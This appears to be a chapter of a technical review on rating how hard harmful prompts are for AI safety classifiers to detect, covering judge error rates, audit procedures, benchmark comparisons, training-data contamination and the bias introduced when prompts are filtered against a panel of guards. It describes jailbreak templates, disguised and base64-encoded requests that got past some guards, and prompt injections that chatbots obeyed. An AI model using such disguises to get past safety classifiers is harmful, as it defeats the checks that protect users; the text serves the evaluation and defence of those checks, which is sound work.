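Maple and colleagues report that their automated judge called 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They had tuned it to avoid the first kind of error, which led to more of the second. They chose the judge using human labels for 859 responses. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed closely on the final verdict (a reliability of 0.88). Each of the others had a single labeller.

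Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and most hazardous ones would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, but this judge flagged only 18.65% of the responses to jailbreaks in the benchmark. The labelled responses must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's typical response.

Chang and colleagues used WildGuard to detect refusals in their study of identically trained chatbots. Two of the researchers audited it by labelling 1,200 responses without seeing WildGuard's labels or which chatbot had answered. On the two sources of adversarial prompts, WildGuard's precision was 0.580 and 0.602, so people agreed with only about six in ten of its "not a refusal" labels. It caught over 90% of the responses that people considered compliant, so nearly all its mistakes were refusals it had missed. In a second audit, of 400 responses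 from the full set of 150 chatbots, precision was 0.553 and 0.484.

These errors roughly doubled the apparent success rate of the jailbreaks. According to WildGuard's labels, the chatbots failed to refuse 52.8% of the time. Correcting for WildGuard's precision lowered this to 27.8%.

The same judge did much better on other material. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), WildGuard agreed with a human annotator on 525 of 540 responses, and on 96% of the responses to harmful prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found 96.3% agreement on responses where its annotators were unanimous, but 89.5% on all responses when the majority label was treated as correct. A judge's error rate on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate on another, and leaving out disputed cases can make a judge look more accurate.

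*ProMoral-Bench* (2026) provides an example of errors concentrated in one part of a dataset. It sent 1,413 of 8,559 judgements to human reviewers, mostly because two automated judges had disagreed. Reviewers overruled the better judge in 359 of those cases, or 26.1% of the ones with complete labels. That judge agreed with the final labels on 95.8% of the whole dataset, but this figure counts every unreviewed judgement as correct. A review triggered by disagreement would also skip the prompts that every guard passes, because the guards agree on them.

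### Finding invalid items from the pattern of answers

Statistics can help to decide which prompts people should check first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score captures everything a benchmark reveals about a model's ability, the answers must follow a Rasch model. Models that do well on one question should then tend to do well on every other, so no two questions should have a negative correlation. The researchers use three signals of a question that breaks this rule:

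- **Tetrachoric correlation** estimates how strongly two questions measure the same underlying trait, treating each right or wrong answer as a cut-off on a continuous scale. The researchers average it over all the other questions.
- **Item scalability** adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the total with what chance would produce.
- **Item-total correlation** compares the answers to one question with the models' total scores.

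A low or negative value marks a question for review. In a guard panel, such a question would be a prompt that weak guards flag and strong guards let through. Negative discrimination indicates the same pattern.

Truong and colleagues applied the first signal to nine benchmarks and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the signal worked best, the experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid. One of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed its questions, including the restaurant and the "bird" prompts. The faults also included marking errors. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the marking software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

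The method can't help with prompts that every classifier misses, because a correlation can't be computed when all the verdicts are the same. It helps little more when four out of five classifiers miss a prompt, because the result then depends on a single verdict. The item-total correlation is positive if the one classifier that caught the prompt has an above-average total, and negative if its total is below average.

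The method also needs more models than most guard panels have. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because detection improved as they added more models and more varied ones. A negative correlation, like a negative discrimination, doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since the prompts may test different abilities.

### An audit by rating

Since no statistic can separate hard prompts from wrong labels at the top of the ranking, people have to read them. An evaluator could do this in five steps:

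1. Group the prompts by how many classifiers missed them. Take every prompt in the top group and a random sample from each lower one.
2. Shuffle them together with some prompts labelled benign, and hide the ratings, the verdicts and the original labels.
3. Give at least two people the same written policy, and have each of them independently mark every prompt as harmful, benign or unclear.
4. Let them discuss their disagreements before anyone compares their answers with the classifiers'. Mark any prompt that they can't settle as disputed.
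5. Weight each sample to represent its whole group, then report the ratings with and without the disputed prompts.

Hiding the ratings matters because an annotator who knows that five guards passed a prompt may be more likely to call it benign. Mixing in benign prompts keeps annotators from assuming that every prompt is harmful.

The labels in the lower groups need checking too. If people relabelled only the top group, their own mistakes would remove hard prompts from it while leaving the lower groups unchanged. Even if a sample of 100 prompts from a lower group contains no wrong labels, up to about 3% of that group could still be mislabelled.

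Weighting can change an audit's result a good deal. In Chang and colleagues' first audit, 40% of the responses came from cases where WildGuard and a second guard disagreed. WildGuard was right on 75.8% of the audited responses, but on 88.0% after each kind of case was weighted by how common it was. Their second audit shows why two annotators may not be enough. The two often differed over whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 27 of 28 such cases, the one who called it a refusal was the person who had registered the study's predictions.

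Suppose the annotators check the 35 prompts in the opening example that all five classifiers missed. They agree that 12 are benign and 16 are harmful, and can't settle the other seven. If they find no errors elsewhere, the evaluator can report three figures:

| Prompts included | Missed by all five | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Without the 12 benign ones | 23 | 988 | 2.3% |
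| Without the 7 disputed ones either | 16 | 981 | 1.6% |

The 16 confirmed prompts keep their rating of 1, and the evaluator can now be fairly confident that they are hard for this panel. The seven disputed ones may be harmful under one reasonable policy and benign under another, so she should list them separately.

Disguised prompts need an extra step, because annotators can miss the harm for the same reason that classifiers do. After annotators have judged the text alone, the evaluator can show them the original request and ask whether the disguised version still contains it. Maple and colleagues similarly use the original prompt as context when they judge responses to disguised ones. If annotators recognise the harmful request only after seeing the original, the prompt is well disguised and should stay in the ranking. If they still can't find the request in the text, the rewriting probably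 removed it.

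## How do difficulty ratings compare with labelled benchmarks?

After people have checked which prompts are harmful, an evaluator may want to compare the difficulty ratings with something outside the panel. Safety benchmarks contain many human labels, but almost none describe how hard a prompt is to detect.

### What the labels record

*DisaBench* (2026), a set of 175 prompts about disability, has unusually detailed labels. Four annotators rated every prompt on seven scales, including how harmful it is, how quickly someone should respond and how badly a person could be hurt. None of the scales measures whether a classifier would detect the harm.

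What an evaluator learns from a comparison depends on the kind of label:

| Label | What agreement with the ratings would show |
|---|---|
| Harmful or benign | Nothing about difficulty, because every rated prompt has the same label |
| Severity | Classifiers miss mild harm more often than serious harm |
| Designed tier or type of attack | The designers' disguises work on classifiers as intended |
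| Harmful response from a chatbot | The same prompts get past classifiers and chatbots |
| Difficulty of the task | Prompts that are hard to answer are also hard to classify |
| Difficulty of detection | People can predict which prompts classifiers miss |

Difficulty ratings measure the same thing as a benchmark's labels only if those labels record how hard each prompt is to detect. A rating could disagree with every other kind of label and still be accurate.

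Some difficulty labels also come from models' results, so they aren't an independent check. ExpGuard's tiers are based on how many of four guards failed. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which covers subjects such as maths, programming and chess, based its difficulties on human results for three datasets and on the results of thousands of language models for three others.

### Severity

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, graded the severity of chatbots' responses, not of prompts. Their scale runs from 0 (safe) to 4. For invasion of privacy, a general discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and ready-to-use ones are level 4. These are the shares of harmful responses that six existing classifiers missed:

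| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 91.5% | 60.3% | 26.6% | 34.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.8% | 53.6% | 22.7% | 24.7% |
| MD-Judge | 82.8% | 37.7% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| WildGuard | 93.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.3% | 30.1% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.9% | 31.5% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Mean of the six | 87.0% | 43.9% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

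The classifiers missed far more of the mild responses, but they did no better on level 4 than on level 3. Some of the level 1 "misses" are probably differences in policy. Yin and colleagues note that other policies may treat level 1 responses as safe, and they excluded these responses when training their own guard, BingoGuard, to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

They also report that a guard's probability of "unsafe" is only weakly correlated with severity. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, the average probability was above 0.9 at every level. These averages presumably cover only the responses that the guard flagged, because Llama Guard 3 called about 90% of level 1 responses safe, and its average over all of them could be at most about 0.55. If so, a guard's confidence in the responses it flags carries little information about severity, even though whether it flags a response depends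 heavily on severity.

The guards' scores are somewhat better at ordering different responses to the same question. Among 279 questions with more than one response, Llama Guard 3's probabilities disagreed with the severity order for 56 (20%), MD-Judge's for 70 (25%) and BingoGuard's for 80 (29%). Random scores would get the order wrong half the time with two responses, and more often with three or four. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the severity labels are noisy. Annotators who graded 200 of the responses had an agreement of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

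*Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset unrelated to the PolyGuard classifier, found a similar pattern in attacks on guards. It started with examples that five guards all flagged, then added adversarial text to get them past the guards. The attacks succeeded less often in high-severity categories. Because all five guards had caught every original example, this result reflects resistance to attack and doesn't show which plain requests are hardest.

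Severity therefore predicts some misses, but it can't replace a difficulty rating, because it doesn't capture the effect of wording that Karne found.

### Designed tiers and disguises

Some benchmarks build difficulty into their questions. *MDIT-Bench* (Jin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that accept images avoid prejudiced answers to multiple-choice questions. The easy tier uses fairly open hate speech from Twitter. In the medium tier, the question's prejudice should be apparent only in combination with a picture. The hard tier repeats the medium questions after a long series of examples with toxic answers (64 in the results shown here). The table shows accuracy for the six models tested on all three tiers, compared with 20% for guessing.

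| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 66.6% | 23.7% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 90.1% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (8B) | 92.0% | 32.5% | 23.1% |
| BLIP2 (13B) | 84.3% | 40.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 62.9% | 67.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 74.3% | 60.5% | 29.4% |

Scores followed the intended order of the tiers for every model except the smaller Qwen2-VL, which did better on the medium tier than on the easy one. But the medium tier may not be hard for the reason its designers intended, which was that models must combine text and image. When Jin and colleagues removed the pictures, the same Qwen model still answered 59.1% of the questions correctly.

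The questions weren't hard for people either. Students who checked a sample identified the toxic answers with 98% accuracy. That figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, because the students were looking for toxic answers while the models were answering the questions.

The hard tier might be easier for a safety classifier. The toxic examples push a chatbot towards a toxic answer, but they give a classifier dozens of extra signs of harm. A panel of classifiers may therefore not reproduce tiers designed for chatbots.

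*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* separates how harmful a prompt is from whether it is disguised. Its benchmark, BELLS, combines each of three levels of harm (benign, borderline and harmful) with two forms (direct and jailbreak). It has 330 direct prompts at each level and over 5,000 jailbreak versions.

Disguising a harmful request often made it easier to catch, and some specialised detectors recognised one only when it came with a jailbreak. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, though both target jailbreaks or prompt injections more than harmful content. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests that the researchers simply converted to base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

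Some detectors flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was inside a jailbreak template. Such a detector will rarely miss harmful requests in that template, so those requests look easy even though the detector isn't detecting the harm.

BELLS can expose this because it includes harmless requests in the same disguises. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the harmful requests in a template and 94% of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is only 5%, but it barely distinguishes the two. An evaluator could correct for this by choosing the detector's threshold on harmless prompts in the same template.

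### What DIA's difficulty labels measure

The DIA dataset has easy, medium and hard labels, but the labels describe how hard a problem is to solve. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Intelligence Assessment*, built it from 150 templates for questions about maths, cybersecurity and computer science. In one, the model must recover a key from a compiled program. No model they tested could solve the hardest questions. A very hard puzzle can be completely harmless, in which case a safety classifier should pass it and it has no detection difficulty.

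*Harnessing Chain-of-Thought Metadata for Task Routing and Adversarial Prompt Detection* compared these labels with a predicted number of reasoning steps. The researchers had a small DeepSeek model solve maths problems and counted its steps. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the number of steps from the words in a question. Its average predictions for DIA were:

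| Expert label | Predicted steps |
|---|---|
| Easy | 7.58 |
| Medium | 7.47 |
| Hard | 8.06 |

(The paper's discussion of limitations swaps the medium and hard figures, but its two results tables agree on this order.)

The hard questions have about half a step more than the easy ones, but the medium questions have slightly fewer. Only 20 prompts were labelled hard. Actual step counts on a small sample were no more consistent. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used the most steps on hard questions, while the 7-billion-parameter version used the most on easy ones.

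The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the expert labels. It labelled about 80% of 300 test prompts correctly, but labelling every prompt easy would have been correct for 73%. It found six of the seven hard prompts and wrongly labelled about 18 others hard. Even perfect results would only have shown that the method can estimate how hard a problem is to solve.

### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

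An evaluator could also compare difficulty ratings with whether chatbots respond harmfully to the prompts. Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven chatbots. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, only 509 (8.5%) drew a harmful response from at least one chatbot. Of these, 159 drew a harmful response from only one chatbot, and 18 from all seven.

Across nearly 42,000 responses, the prompt's label matched the response's label only 50.46% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.06. A language model labelled the responses, but its mistakes don't explain the low agreement, because two people who labelled 1,050 responses agreed with the prompt labels only 57 to 61% of the time.

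The mix of prompts partly explains this. About 84% of the "malicious" prompts are prompt injections, and a chatbot can obey an injection without writing anything harmful. The totals are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary harmful requests than they appear.

Response labels would be a poor substitute for detection difficulty. At least 2,669 of the 3,178 malicious prompts drew no harmful response, so they would all tie for last place in a ranking based on those labels. Guards' scores also barely predicted harmful responses. When given only the prompt, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had an average precision (how well harmful cases rank near the top) of 0.037 and 0.041, compared with about 0.036 for random ranking.

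Still, the chatbots' failures overlap. If all seven had failed independently at their average rates, there would be practically no prompt on which they all failed, so 18 such prompts is far more than chance would produce. Related models also shared failures. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and none of the other four did.

### Prompts that guards may have seen before

Prompts from public benchmarks can look easier than they are, because developers may have trained the guards on them. Suppose each of five guards would miss a prompt 50% of the time if it had not trained on it, and 5% of the time if it had. If three of the guards have trained on the prompt, its expected average miss rate falls from 50% to 23%. It would then rank as easier than an unseen prompt that the guards miss 30% of the time.

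Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2's fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Part of the gap comes from benign prompts. Young's category totals imply that 500 of the public prompts were benign, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything scores better on the public set. Subtracting the benign prompts gives approximate catch rates for the harmful ones. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten new benign prompts.

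| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but the model caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 were real and large.

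Young acknowledges that even a real drop doesn't prove that a guard trained on the public prompts. The new prompts, which Young wrote, may be harder. Many of them present a request as ordinary business or research, while the prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench tend to state the harm openly.

Karne's results suggest that wording explains at least part of the gap. His requests also came from public datasets, but he generated new versions of each. Qwen3Guard missed most of the indirect versions but almost none of the blunt ones, so new wording alone didn't make it fail. It may still have learned to recognise the topics from public data.

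A guard can also learn a style of wording without seeing the test prompts. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of other requests, it caught 98% of the requests that the chatbot answered, up from 24%, but it also raised more false alarms. The difficulty of these requests therefore depended on whether the guard had been trained on similar wording.

Public prompts can still be hard for guards to classify. At least seven of Young's ten guards misclassified each of 291 prompts. Only 145 of all the prompts tested were new, so at least 146 of the 291 came from public sources. Many were role-play jailbreaks, a type of attack that has circulated for years.

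To check for contamination, an evaluator could compare guards released before and after a dataset was published. If only the later guards catch most of its prompts, they may have been trained on them. But later guards may also be better in general, so the evaluator should test both groups on newly written prompts in the same style. If the later guards miss fewer of the published prompts but not fewer of the new ones, that would point to contamination.

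### Testing ratings against expert judgement

The most direct test of a label-free rating is to compare it with experts' ratings of detection difficulty. The experts would answer a specific question, such as "Out of 100 current safety classifiers, how many would miss this prompt?" They should answer without seeing any classifier verdicts. The evaluator would calculate the rank correlation between their answers and the label-free ratings, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

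No published study appears to have compared ratings of detection difficulty with labelled benchmarks. Karne's annotators came closest, but they ranked wordings by how openly each stated the harm, not by how many classifiers would miss it.

Random error would lower the correlation even if the experts and the panel were measuring the same thing. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the experts × reliability of the ratings)

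Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences. In the earlier beta-binomial example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the reliability of ratings from K independent classifiers is K/(K + *a* + *b*), or 0.56 for a panel of five. If the experts' ratings have a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect true correlation between the panel's and experts' ratings would appear as about 0.63.

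A low correlation could also mean that the experts are wrong, since classifiers react to features that people overlook. The test shows whether people can predict difficulty, but not whether the experts or the panel is right when they disagree.

### Predicting another classifier's misses

A second test is whether the ratings predict which prompts a classifier outside the panel will miss. The evaluator rates the prompts without using that classifier, then calculates the AUC, which is the chance that a random prompt the classifier missed has a higher rating than a random prompt it caught. Ties count as half.

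Suppose the outside classifier misses prompts rated 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and catches prompts rated 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Pairing each miss with each catch gives nine pairs. The missed prompt has the higher rating in seven of them, and one pair is tied, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83.

Harsh and colleagues' StrongREJECT results show how difficulty ratings can fail. The four leading guards caught every prompt, so a panel of those four would rate every prompt 0. Because the ratings are all tied, their AUC for predicting Qwen Guard's 70 misses would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

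In Karne's study, 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than if their failures were independent. Ratings from some of these monitors would therefore probably help predict which requests others would miss, but not in every case.

The evaluator should repeat the test leaving out each classifier in turn, along with its close relatives. Otherwise a good result may only show that related classifiers make the same mistakes. The evaluator should also calculate the AUC separately for each source of prompts. In a mixed set, a rating could do well by separating an easy dataset from a hard one while failing to rank the prompts within either.

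Wrong harm labels can make the result look better than it is. If the panel and the outside classifier both pass a harmless prompt that is mislabelled as harmful, the test counts this as a successful prediction.

### Comparing known groups

The evaluator can also check whether the ratings differ between groups of prompts in ways she has good reason to expect. Karne's requests suit this check because each indirect version has a blunt version with the same aim. If the ratings measure detection difficulty, most indirect versions should be rated harder than their blunt versions. Comparing the two versions of each request also keeps differences in topic and severity from affecting the result.

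Harm categories are less suitable. In Harsh and colleagues' tests, 11 of the 14 guards caught a smaller share of profanity than of violent content, but the other three did the reverse. MD-Judge caught 98.9% of violent content and 43.1% of profanity, while EthicalEye caught 18.6% and 92.3%. The expected difference would therefore depend partly on which guards are in the panel.

Toxicity scores are another possible way to form groups. Harsh and colleagues' largest source gives each text a score from an automatic toxicity scorer. Their published results for different cut-offs allow an estimate of how often Qwen Guard flagged texts in each range:

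| Toxicity score | Flagged by Qwen Guard |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 77% |
| Above 0.7 | 89% |

The trend is in the expected direction, but it mainly shows that two classifiers agree. Many of the texts in the lowest range may be harmless, and Qwen Guard would be correct to pass them. Groups based on another classifier's scores are therefore weaker evidence than pairs of prompts that people have confirmed contain the same harmful request.

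Even a clear difference between such pairs wouldn't show that the individual ratings are accurate. A method that rated every indirect prompt 0.6 and every blunt prompt 0.1 would pass the test without identifying which indirect prompts are hardest. To test whether the ratings can identify them, the evaluator could check whether they predict which indirect prompts an outside classifier misses.

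## What happens when difficulty ratings are used to choose prompts?

An evaluator can use difficulty ratings to build a test from the hardest prompts, to pick examples for training a new classifier, or to set the mix of easy and hard prompts in a red-team test. But choosing prompts by their ratings makes the ratings of the chosen prompts less accurate.

### The selection effect

Suppose every prompt in a set has a true miss probability of 0.5. Five independent classifiers judge each one, and the evaluator keeps the prompts that at least four of them miss. All five miss a prompt 1/32 of the time and exactly four miss it 5/32 of the time, so she keeps about 19% of the set. The panel's average miss rate on those prompts is

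(1 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.83

Suppose a researcher keeps the prompts that a panel of classifiers missed most often, but these are no harder than the ones she discarded. The panel missed them more often by chance, so a new classifier still misses only half of them.

Real prompts differ in difficulty, so selection usually finds some harder ones. In the earlier beta-binomial example, where average difficulty was 0.25, the same rule would keep about 7% of the prompts. The panel's classifiers would miss these prompts 85% of the time on average, but a new classifier would miss only 58% of them. Selection would therefore more than double the average difficulty, but the panel's figure overstates the increase.

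The remedy is to select prompts with one panel of guards and measure their difficulty with another. An evaluator with ten guards could choose prompts with five of them and report how often the other five miss those prompts. The two panels should come from different model families, because guards from the same family tend to miss the same prompts. The evaluator also has to keep the set of prompts fixed after measuring. If she drops the prompts that the second panel caught, she has used that panel for selection too and needs a third to measure difficulty.

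In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) chose prompts by how hard they were for chatbots to resist. They used published attack methods to turn 200 harmful requests into a large pool of disguised prompts, ran the pool on four small chatbots, and kept the 500 prompts that succeeded against the most of them. These prompts were also harder for ten other chatbots to resist, with an attack success rate of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for 500 random prompts from the pool.

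In a wider test, 10 of 13 outside chatbots had a higher attack success rate than the average of the four used to select the prompts. The selection effect alone would have made the outside chatbots' rates lower, but one of the four, Llama 2, is unusually cautious and lowers their average. Comparing two panels of chatbots on the selected prompts mixes the selection effect with differences in the panels' strength. Also running both panels on a random sample of the pool would separate the two.

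### Hard tests can be worse at comparing models

Choosing the hardest prompts made the chatbots harder to tell apart. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues found that the share of chatbot pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap fell from 86.7% with random prompts to 71.1% with the hardest ones.

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found the reverse in *SSP-Bench*. They generate new safety prompts from records of real AI incidents and define a prompt's difficulty as the share of models that fail on it. When they selected prompts by difficulty alone, 93.2% of pairs of models in a separate testing panel differed by more than one percentage point, compared with 85.2% for random selections of the same size.

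The results probably differ because the average failure rates started at different levels. A prompt's results vary most between models when half of them fail. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, selection raised the average failure rate from 53% to 82%, moving it away from 50%. In *SSP-Bench*, the 14 chatbots in the main safety results failed only about 18% of the time even on the final set, so choosing harder prompts moved the average towards 50%. To rank guards, an evaluator should therefore choose prompts with a miss rate near 50%, even if harder ones are available.

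### Why a filtered set penalises the panel

Filtering prompts against a panel biases the resulting set against the classifiers on that panel. Suppose three guards each miss half of all the prompts in the first example. The first was on the panel, the second's verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, and the third is unrelated to the first. On the selected prompts, they will miss 83%, 67% and 50% on average. A leaderboard based on those prompts would rank the third guard best and the first worst, although all three are equally good.

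This problem first drew attention in work on adversarial filtering, which uses a model to remove easy items from a dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a version called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
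3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of those predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the most predictable examples and repeat.

They applied AFLite to SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the accuracy of three models, and of people, when different models did the filtering:

| Tested | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
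|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

(The ESIM that filtered and the ESIM in the first row used different word representations.)

Switching the filter from ESIM to BERT lowered BERT's accuracy by another 12.9 points and RoBERTa's by 7.5. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by a further 8.8 points and BERT's by 4.8. Each switch lowered accuracy most for the model that became the filter. RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 4.2 points with the ESIM filter, 9.6 with the BERT filter and 5.6 with the RoBERTa filter. The filtered training sets were also smaller, but that explains little of the overall drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random set the size of the smallest filtered set.

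Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this directly. They filtered only the test data of four language datasets, using 18 models in turn, and ranked all 18 on each filtered set. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly everyone. On one dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking changed from filter to filter. When a model took a test filtered with its own pretrained base, it usually fell several places, and it never rose. (The weakest models had no room to fall.)

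ANLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool a particular model, shows signs of the same problem. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most models did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse.

Some of the ranking changes were noise, because the models' scores bunched together on the hardest sets. The filters also tended to select examples on which human annotators disagreed, and stronger filters did so more. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which could spread the penalty across them but wouldn't fix the disputed labels. They also advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the models that filtered it.

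Later tests on safety data found less bias. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues rebuilt their set without the Llama models on the selecting panel, and then without the Gemma model. The attack success rates of four outside models from those families fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and only one model changed rank. The falls are consistent with a penalty, but small. The outside models were different sizes or versions from the ones on the panel, so they were less closely related than models that share a pretrained base. Three of the four also had success rates above 90%, which left little room for a penalty to show.

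*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, examines the opposite risk, that using models to filter the questions might raise the safety scores of their families. Only two of the five families used for filtering scored above a comparison group that wasn't involved. *JMedEthicBench* attributes their higher scores to strong safety training, but comparing families can't rule out that filtering bias also contributed. Rebuilding the question set without one family is a better test because it compares each model's scores on both versions of the set.

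Deniz and colleagues replaced the three small models that guide their prompt generation with three stronger ones. The rankings of the test models before and after the change had a Kendall correlation of 0.928, where 1 means identical rankings. This is reassuring about the generation step, but in this test they didn't replace the different group of models that makes the final selection.

When guards are being compared, the simplest solution is to exclude from the ranking the guards whose ratings were used to choose the prompts, along with closely related guards. If they have to be included, the evaluator can rank all the guards on a random sample of the original pool of prompts.

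### Choosing training examples

Hard examples can teach a classifier more than easy ones it already handles. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 182,000 SNLI examples that a milder round of filtering left, and compared it with versions trained on 182,000 random examples and on all 550,000. They then tested the models on data from other sources:

| Test | Filtered third | Random third | All the data |
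|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading word overlap | 94.1% | 56.6% | 88.4% |
| Misleading word sequences | 46.3% | 19.6% | 28.2% |
| World knowledge | 53.9% | 56.4% | 51.8% |

Models trained on the filtered examples did best on the two tests that catch reliance on superficial cues, which the filtering is meant to remove. They did slightly worse on world knowledge than models trained on random examples. For image classification, training on the hard 40% of the data that the filter kept gave 10.4% accuracy on a set of difficult photographs, which was better than the 8.5% from a random 40% but well below the 20.6% from all the data. Sreedhar and colleagues gave safety guards extra training on difficult samples, which brought only a small gain.

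Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, argues that variety matters more when training data are scarce. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Checkervarty trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and each probe was trained on between 10 and 590 of them. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 separate sets of conversations, each of a different kind, and repeated the main comparisons on four probed models.

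Checkervarty measured the half-gain size, the number of training samples that gives a probe half of its eventual improvement.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median half-gain size overall | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| Half-gain size using only the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Share of the gain without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | about two thirds |
| AUC on other kinds after training on one | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

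Any single kind of conversation took about the same number of samples to learn, but instruction probes needed far more data overall because learning one kind of failure, such as an unjustified refusal, helped less with the others. Checkervarty estimates that this accounted for 79% of the gap in data needed between instructions and the other two concepts with generated data, and 66% with real conversations.

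"Difficulty" in this study means how many samples a probe needs to learn one kind of conversation, not how many classifiers miss a prompt. The results therefore don't show that prompts many classifiers miss make poor training data. In a test closer to that question, language models wrote conversations to fool the current probe over ten rounds. This raised the AUC by 0.12 for instructions, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. The probes started with only 50 samples each, and none of the final probes beat the best one trained on ordinary generated data.

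The two sets of results are compatible. AFLite started with 550,000 examples, many of them redundant, so it could remove most of them and still keep plenty of variety. In a small pool, selecting only for difficulty can remove the variety too. Suppose a pool has 100 prompts in each of ten disguises. Five guards, whose errors are independent, all miss 80% of prompts in the same one disguise and 30% of prompts in the other nine. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that at least four guards miss, she will keep about 74 in the hard disguise and 28 in the other nine combined. A classifier trained on these prompts would have only about three examples of each of those nine disguises.

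She can avoid this by choosing the hardest prompts within each disguise. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues tried a similar method when choosing prompts for a test set. Choosing the most successful prompts overall left out 22.5% of the original harmful requests. Taking prompts for each request in turn covered all of them but lowered the attack success rate from 81.8% to 73.3%.

### Planning the spread of difficulty

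Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter recommends writing a specification before building a red-team test. It has four parts:

- **Attack taxonomy:** the categories of attack or harm to test.
- **Coverage requirements:** the minimum number of prompts in each category.
- **Difficulty targets:** the intended spread of difficulty within each category.
- **Scoring rubric:** the rules for deciding what counts as a failure.

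The chapter compares 50 testers who each spend an hour on many types of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one type. The testers cover more categories, but the experts write harder prompts. Setting targets for both coverage and difficulty reveals the gaps that either approach leaves.

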